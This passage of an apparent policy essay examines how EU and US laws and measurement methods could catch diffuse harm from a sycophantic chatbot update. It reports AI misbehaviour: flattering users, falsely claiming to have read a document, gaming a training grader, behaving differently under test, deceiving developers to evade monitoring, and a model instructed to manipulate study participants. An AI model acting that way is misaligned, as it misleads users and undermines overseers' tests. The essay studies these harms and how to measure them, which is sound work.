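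The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a person who became depressed after months of chatbot use could bring a claim. She might succeed with statistical evidence too weak to win an American case. The court must presume causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This presumption would add very little if "likely" meant a probability above one half, so a claimant whose probability of causation is one in three has some hope. No court has yet decided whether a probability that low is enough.

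The update gives Ruth no claim under the directive, because self-righteousness is not a medical condition. She could not recover the $900 for her floor either, since the chatbot's false answer cost her money but did not damage anything she owned. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) interprets the two directives as a sign that lawmakers recognise how hard AI harms are to prove. But it compares the slowest and most diffuse of these harms to environmental damage, which existing insurance and compensation schemes have never handled well.

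### American laws about catastrophes

The best-known American laws on advanced AI require companies to look for much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a summary of their risk assessment. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

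SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
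- evades the control of its developer or user

The sycophantic update does not meet this definition. Even if it contributed to 51 suicides, they would be separate incidents, and none would involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a model out of control. SB 53 also requires a developer to tell the state if a model deceives the developer to get around its monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This duty does not cover deception of users, such as a model falsely telling Ruth that it has read her insurance policy.

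The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or crimes that a model commits largely by itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Like SB 53, it does not cover Ruth's case.

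Published plans can still help outsiders hold a company to its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without precautions that its own plan required. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group could make it without showing an injury or obtaining documents through discovery. If developers also had to publish their sycophancy tests, the group could check those too.

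### Companion chatbots

Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to covering everyday conversation. Since January 2026 it has applied to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition could cover a general chatbot like Ruth's, though it leaves out customer service bots and some work tools. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If users might reasonably think they are talking to a person, the operator must tell them it is an AI. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break.

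From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many users they referred to crisis services. That count covers only people in crisis. Lawmakers removed two provisions that might have done more for Ruth: a restriction on rewards that encourage people to keep chatting and a requirement for outside audits. People can sue under SB 243 for at least $1,000 per violation, which would make a small harm worth a lawyer's time. But the violation must have caused them an actual injury, and making a chatbot more agreeable is not a violation.

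The FTC has a broader power to demand reports from companies without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they test for negative effects, especially on children. If the FTC sent the same questions to the company behind the update, the company could truthfully answer that it had not measured sycophancy. This would not help Ruth directly, but the company would have to disclose that it had chosen not to check.

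Congress may go further. As of December 4, 2026, there were three major proposals, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Ruth's sister is a third party, but a model that flatters Ruth is hardly acting against her sister. An approval process built to find dangerous models would probably let the update through. Evaluators inside the company would be well placed to notice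 the change if someone asked them to look.

### The same update under each law

| Law | When someone must look | Who looks | Who sees the results | The sycophantic update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | When a regulator or complainant suspects a violation | Regulators | Regulators | Legal, because its effects are too slight |
| AI Act, most capable models | Before release, at intervals and after material changes | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Office, with some public summaries | The developer decides whether it is a systemic risk |
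| Digital Services Act | Yearly, and before critical new functions | The company, auditors and approved researchers | Regulators, researchers and partly the public | May appear in a 2028 report, if the chat function counts |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | After an injury | The injured person | The court | A claim only for users with a recognised illness |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Before a new or substantially modified model's release | The developer | The state, with public summaries | Outside both laws |
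| SB 243 | While the chatbot is running | The operator | The state | No violation |
| FTC inquiry | When the FTC asks | The company answers questions | The FTC, and the public if it reports | Visible only if the company measured it |

None of these laws expressly requires a company to measure how often its chatbot sides with users who are in the wrong, or to publish the result. The AI Act and the DSA could come to require this if the Commission interprets systemic risk broadly. Where chat is covered, the two laws would also complement each other, because the AI Office could require a test before release and researchers could check the results afterwards.

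### Whether the tests are worth their cost

Companies object that duties like these are expensive. If a proper experiment on the effects of an update cost $1 million, that would be one cent per user for a company with 100 million users, but $20 per user for a start-up with 50,000. A company that updated its chatbot every month would pay $12 million a year, and its users would wait longer for improvements unrelated to flattery.

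For a large company, the experiment costs little compared with the harm it might reveal. Fixing the shopping assistant would bring society a net gain of $180 million, so a $1 million experiment that would reliably detect such a problem is worth running if the chance of finding one is greater than 1 in 180. Thresholds based on size can exempt the start-up, but thresholds based on computing power, as in SB 53, are a poor guide to diffuse harm, because a small company can build a very flattering companion app on someone else's model and attract two million users.

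European lawmakers have taken the cost objection seriously. They postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They left the duties on the most capable models in place.

### Vague duties

Companies cannot easily tell in advance what counts as "significant harm" or "systemic risk". The Future of Privacy Forum finds parts of the manipulation ban highly subjective. Vague rules may lead cautious companies to withdraw useful features and less scrupulous ones to pay lawyers for long assessments that find no problems. When the large platforms published their first DSA risk assessments in late 2024, civil society groups complained that many of the conclusions had little data to support them.

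Precise rules have the opposite weakness. SB 53 is clear, but it plainly does not cover Ruth's case. The AI Act's general wording can cover sycophantic chatbots, even though its negotiators finished before most people had heard of them. A sensible compromise is to put a broad duty in the statute and specific tests in a code that experts can revise, which is roughly the European approach. The Code of Practice would be more useful for diffuse harm if it named sycophancy as something to measure, because a company could then no longer decide for itself that sycophancy was too minor to examine.

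### Official power over speech

The most serious objection is that a government could use these duties to control what people hear. An official who decides what counts as a negative effect on public debate can press companies to favour some opinions over others. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk was due to interview Donald Trump on X, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton wrote to remind Musk of his duties under the DSA. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues, but such a letter might make companies feel threatened even when no formal case follows.

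Requiring a company to measure and disclose a chatbot's behaviour is less dangerous than letting officials demand changes to its answers. Giving researchers access helps, since critics of the government can use it too. But the DSA also requires companies to reduce the risks they find, and the Commission judges whether they have done enough.

American courts are suspicious even of laws that only require companies to look for harm. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court reasoned that the state was forcing companies to give opinions about speech and, in effect, to censor it on the state's behalf. A general duty to assess a chatbot's effects on public debate would probably fail for the same reason.

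A narrower duty might survive. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has been more lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. The share of false premises that a chatbot accepts comes close to this, because testers can use premises that are easy to check, such as a wrong capital for France. Requiring companies to disclose how often a chatbot wrongly sides with the user in a quarrel would be harder to defend, because someone would first have to decide who was wrong. On political questions, a government that chose the correct answers would be doing what the objectors fear, so a workable test would have to compare how the chatbot treats the two sides.

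## Measuring harm when nobody complains

A law can order a company to look for slight harms, but the company still needs a way to find them. The imaginary update of February 2027 raised the rate at which a chatbot sided with users who were in the wrong from 50 to 55 per cent. The company could look for such a change by testing the model before release, analysing real conversations, or giving different users different versions and comparing the results. It could also wait for incident reports, which is the cheapest method but the least likely to work.

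### Sycophancy tests before release

To test a model for sycophancy, developers give it prompts likely to draw flattery and have a grader, usually another model, score its replies. The result depends heavily on the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 both endorsed the user in 91 per cent of the advice answers that took a clear position. They tested an older GPT-4o, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But a company could truthfully report that sycophancy had fallen by nearly two-thirds while its chatbot still told people like Ruth that they were right.

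OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way learns to satisfy the grader, so if the final test uses a similar grader, the score may improve more than the behaviour does. Testers can reduce this problem with prompts and graders not used in training.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a harder test. Researchers take real conversations that users shared as feedback, in which an older Claude model flattered the user. They give a new model the first part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, then see whether it changes course. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This is a good way to compare two models, but it doesn't show how often either flatters people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked conversations that had already gone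 wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives a similar warning about its deliberately difficult tests of emotional reliance.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues say this has become more common. It is probably less of a problem in tests for sycophancy than in tests for dangerous capabilities, because an everyday message, such as one about a sister, looks much the same whether a user or a tester types it.

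### Whether test scores predict effects on people

All these tests measure replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also measured how the replies affected people. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds.

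Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation. The researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt, on half of the participants. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus.

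In the policy conversations, an automated grader found manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them and 8.8 per cent when it didn't. Both versions persuaded more people than the cards did, but the difference between them was not significant. If the tactics were what persuaded people, the version told to use them should have moved people considerably further. On investments, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing views but did not win over significantly more of those who disagreed. It changed more minds than the other version only on supplements.

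People were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear more often when people were already resisting. Still, a company that cut its model's manipulative replies by two-thirds could not assume that the model had become less persuasive.

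The count may also be a measure of harm in itself. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, in which a model bypasses someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, such as a bad investment. On this view, Gemini wrongs a person by trying to frighten her into a decision, even if she ignores it. A regulator who agreed could act on the count alone, but one who cared about effects on votes or savings would need the experiment.

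The experiment also has limits. The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so they invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants this afterwards. People may give up an opinion about an imaginary supplement more easily than a grudge against a sister. Indian participants also differed from American or British ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from Americans may be a poor guide to the effects on users elsewhere.

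Google DeepMind (2026) uses these evaluations to test its models, and has added an exploratory threshold for manipulation to its safety rules. The threshold concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. A model that slightly changed everyone's beliefs and behaviour might never reach it, although Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

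### What 1.5 million conversations show

Once a model is in use, its developer can study what it tells people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They asked, among other things, whether a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace her moral judgments with Claude's, or lead her to hand over personal decisions. They called this "disempowerment potential".

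A small model first discarded conversations irrelevant to these questions, such as most programming. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each question. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and wrote a summary of each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

Of the three severe ratings, the most common was for potential to create false beliefs, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude usually contributed by agreeing with something the user already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. Signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Some people sent messages Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it. About 8 per cent of conversations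 about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate on one of the three questions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with the same rate and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind daily. The rate is rather uncertain. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that called every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. Small errors also matter a great deal when the harm is rare. About 1,140 conversations in the sample were rated severe, and a grader that wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750 of them.

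Ruth's conversation would probably count as mild, the level for ordinary sycophancy. Anthropic's later study of personal guidance is closer to her problem. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 per cent when people argued with Claude and 9 per cent when they didn't.

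A company that repeated this analysis after every update would have a fair chance of noticing the imaginary update. Its grader would still have only Ruth's side of the quarrel, so it could detect Claude condemning her sister on thin evidence but not whether the sister deserved it. The analysis also cannot establish but-for causation because, as Anthropic acknowledges, transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked.

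### Why user ratings miss the problem

Companies already collect complaints cheaply through the thumbs-down button. Sharma and colleagues checked whether it would have revealed these harms, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average on all three questions. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice or judgments against their own values, often because those signs included regret.

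The button therefore detects harm only when users regret it, and most people who had taken on a false belief expressed no regret. A company that trained its model directly on these ratings could make the problem more common. The model Anthropic uses in training to predict which answers people prefer did somewhat better than the raw ratings suggest. When the researchers used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, the rate of harmful answers did not change much, so it gave no reliable protection.

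These problems also became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, especially from about June. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. New models may have contributed, but people may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations.

### Comparing two versions during release

A company can find out what an update does to people by giving it to some users at random while others keep the old version, then surveying both groups. The number of people needed in each group is about

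n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / effect)²

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and the effect is the difference between the groups' averages. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Because the ratio is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

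| Effect to detect | Standard deviation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points on a 100-point scale | 25 points | 390 |
| 1 point on a 100-point scale | 25 points | 9,800 |
| The eight-week covert persuasion effect (0.034 standard deviations) | 1 | 13,600 |
| The imaginary update's effect on willingness to repair (0.0245 points out of 7) | 1.9 points | 94,000 |

The last row is based on Cheng and colleagues' live chats, in which a flattering chatbot lowered people's willingness to repair a conflict by 0.49 points compared with a critical one. The imaginary update changes the verdict in five of every 100 quarrels in which the user is wrong. If each changed verdict had the full effect, average willingness would fall by 0.05 × 0.49, or 0.0245 points. The standard deviation of 1.9 is a rough estimate from the experiment's confidence interval.

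If 2 per cent of users answered the survey, the company would have to invite 4.7 million people in each group. A company with 100 million users could do that, but a start-up with 50,000 could not. Outside researchers would struggle to recruit so many people, and they can't decide which version a company's users receive.

If the survey asks for opinions before and after, and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required number falls by 64 per cent, from 9,800 to about 3,500. Researchers could also use a smaller sample by splitting the problem in two. They would need about 1,570 quarrels per version to detect the rise from 50 to 55 per cent in mistaken verdicts, and a separate experiment the size of Cheng and colleagues' to estimate the effect of one such verdict. Multiplying the two results gives an estimate of the total effect. This is less direct than surveying real users, but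 outsiders could do it if the company kept both versions available.

Developers already run half of the full experiment when they compare models on real traffic. In early trials of GPT-5, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This was a useful check on the laboratory scores, but the figures come from a sample of the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI did not report asking the users in each group about their beliefs or relationships. Its earlier small trial of the April 2025 update found that users liked the new version.

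A better survey would wait a few weeks and ask about life outside the chat, such as whether the user has spoken to the person she was angry with. It would also have to follow people who stopped using the product. If the blunter version drove away users who hate criticism, the remaining users might seem humbler even if the chatbot hadn't changed them.

Randomising individuals works poorly for measuring damage to shared knowledge. If half of all programmers stop posting answers in public, the other half lose those answers too, so comparing the two groups could show no difference even though both are worse off. Researchers would have to compare whole communities instead. For Nina's algebra, they could randomise schools, which already record exam results.

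### What incident registers record

Public databases collect reports of harm from AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of these databases into a list of 9,001 incidents since 2016, then checked whether the companies involved had warned investors about that type of risk. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the incident.

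In half of these cases the company had not disclosed the type of risk at either time. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as crashes of Tesla cars using driver assistance, but only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation and damage to the supply of news. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini generated a message telling a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company had disclosed the type of risk in the first case but not the second.

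Disclosure has improved since ChatGPT's release, but hardly at all for social system harms. Companies left out 99 per cent of these before 2024 and have left out 96 per cent since. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm tends to enter the filings when somebody can make the company pay for it. A person whose privacy a company has violated can complain or sue, but few individuals have a claim over a weaker press. If this explanation is right, the filings have the same gaps as liability law. Disclosures to investors aren't meant to protect the public, so these omissions aren't evidence that the companies broke the law.

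The databases also miss harms because they depend on media coverage. Someone must notice a harm, connect it with AI and interest a journalist. Martin's collapse might well get an entry, but Ruth's month of silence would not. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents. Only 169, or 9 per cent, were social system harms, and that share reflects what journalists found as well as what happened. A register also counts an episode as one incident whether it affected one person or 100 million, so if a reporter discovered the imaginary update, its five million mistaken verdicts a month would be a single entry.

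### How drug regulators find harms that no doctor can see

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. Doctors' reports work well for detecting side effects that are rare and striking. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus. Within a year, officials had received 15 reports of babies with a kind of bowel blockage unusual at that age, and they suspended the vaccine's use.

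Reports worked badly for the painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common, and a doctor whose elderly patient had one had no reason to blame an arthritis pill. The harm showed only when researchers compared large groups. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug in 2004, patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 on a placebo. In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and colleagues used the records of 1.4 million patients to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

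Based on the trial's rates, the probability that Vioxx caused a particular patient's heart attack was (1.50 − 0.78) / 1.50, or 48 per cent. That is just short of the civil standard of more than 50 per cent, even though the drug harmed tens of thousands of people. Merck still paid $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle most of the lawsuits. Courts can deal with this kind of harm once somebody has measured it, provided the victims have injuries that the law recognises.

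In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would routinely look for such harms. The system, now called Sentinel, leaves patients' records with insurers and hospitals. The FDA sends each organisation a program, which the organisation runs on its own records, returning only the totals. A regulator could do something similar with chatbots. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions their graders used, so other companies could run the same analysis and return comparable rates.

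Harm from chatbots is harder to track than harm from drugs, partly because some of the outcomes go unrecorded. Hospitals record heart attacks, and researchers can link them to prescriptions. Schools could supply Nina's marks, but nobody keeps a record of phone calls that Ruth didn't make. A drug also stays the same for years, whereas a chatbot may change before a study of it is finished. Surveys during release would have to provide much of the outcome data that medical records provide for drugs.

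### Who should do the measuring

The developer can measure harm most easily because it has the conversations, the old model and the users. It also has reasons not to look, and if it does look, it has many chances to choose a measure that makes its product seem safer. Anthropic's study shows that a company will sometimes publish unwelcome results about its own product, but other companies may not do the same, and Anthropic could stop.

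An independent verification organisation could check the developer's work, an option Wilf-Townsend lists among the alternatives to relying on courts. It could keep a secret set of quarrels for testing each new model, regrade a random sample of conversations and confirm that the company had reported every comparison it ran. There is some evidence that outside scrutiny changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an audit that published gaps in AI systems' error rates, which the systems' makers then reduced.

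The verifier's reliability would depend largely on who chose and paid it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. An AI company that could pick its own verifier would have a reason to pick a lenient one. A regulator could instead assign verifiers and collect the fees from companies.

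Regulators can also compel reluctant companies to cooperate, but few have the staff to grade millions of conversations. The regulator could decide what companies must measure, companies could run the analysis on their own servers, and verifiers could repeat part of it. The regulator should choose the measure before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a company that found its users were slower to apologise could instead report that they were pleased with the advice.

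### Privacy and consent

Ruth might reasonably object to a study of her quarrel, even one meant to protect her. Automated summaries help because no researcher has to read what she wrote, but the company's software still searches her private conversations for signs of weakness. If the company kept the results for each user, it could use them to sell her things. A rule that let only group totals leave the system and required the rest to be deleted soon would reduce that danger, but it would also make long-term effects harder to study. Sharma and colleagues had to study trends in rated conversations because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary ones long enough.

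Experimenting on users also raises the question of consent. In 2014 Facebook revealed that it had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their moods would change. The effect was tiny, but many people were outraged that the company hadn't asked permission. Randomised releases, which keep some users on the old version, seem open to the same objection. But companies usually give an untested update to everyone, also without asking, which exposes more people to an unknown risk.

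A company that deliberately makes a chatbot more manipulative to study the effects should use volunteers, involve an ethics committee and explain the study to participants afterwards, as in the Google DeepMind study. For an ordinary update, the company could tell users that it compares versions, let them opt out and ask for consent before sending a survey. Users who agree to the survey may differ from those who refuse, but the comparison remains fair as long as users of each version agree at the same rate.

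### Which changes in belief count as harm

A survey can show that a chatbot update made people angrier with their relatives, but not whether that was bad, since such anger is sometimes justified. Chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories, which few would call a harm.

Accuracy is the easiest standard to apply where the facts are clear. If users of the new version are more likely to believe that their insurance excludes a leak it covers, we can object without deciding what they should value. Questions about quarrels and politics often have no agreed answer, so Sharma and colleagues judge a conversation partly by whether it leaves people acting on their own values, which they think each person must discover for herself. This means a company doesn't decide what Ruth ought to want, but her values are seldom clear from a transcript.

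The definition also determines which harms get counted. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so Nina's algebra might not qualify. Ruth's sister is not covered either, because the definition concerns the person using the chatbot.

One could ask users. The company might tell Ruth a month later that her chatbot tends to take people's side, show her what a more neutral version would have said, and ask which response she would rather have had. Her choice would be better evidence than a thumbs-up given during a quarrel. This method would fail for people who have come to believe something false and are still grateful to the chatbot for it, and it would leave out everyone else the advice affected.

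No single standard covers all these cases, so it would be safer to publish several measurements than one official harm score. A report on the imaginary update could give the rate of mistaken verdicts, the share of users who had made up with the other person, and what users thought of the advice a month later. On political subjects, it could show how far opinions moved in each direction without saying which was right. Legislators could then debate openly how large a change should require a company to act, instead of leaving the company's researchers to decide this by choosing where "mild" ends and "moderate" begins.
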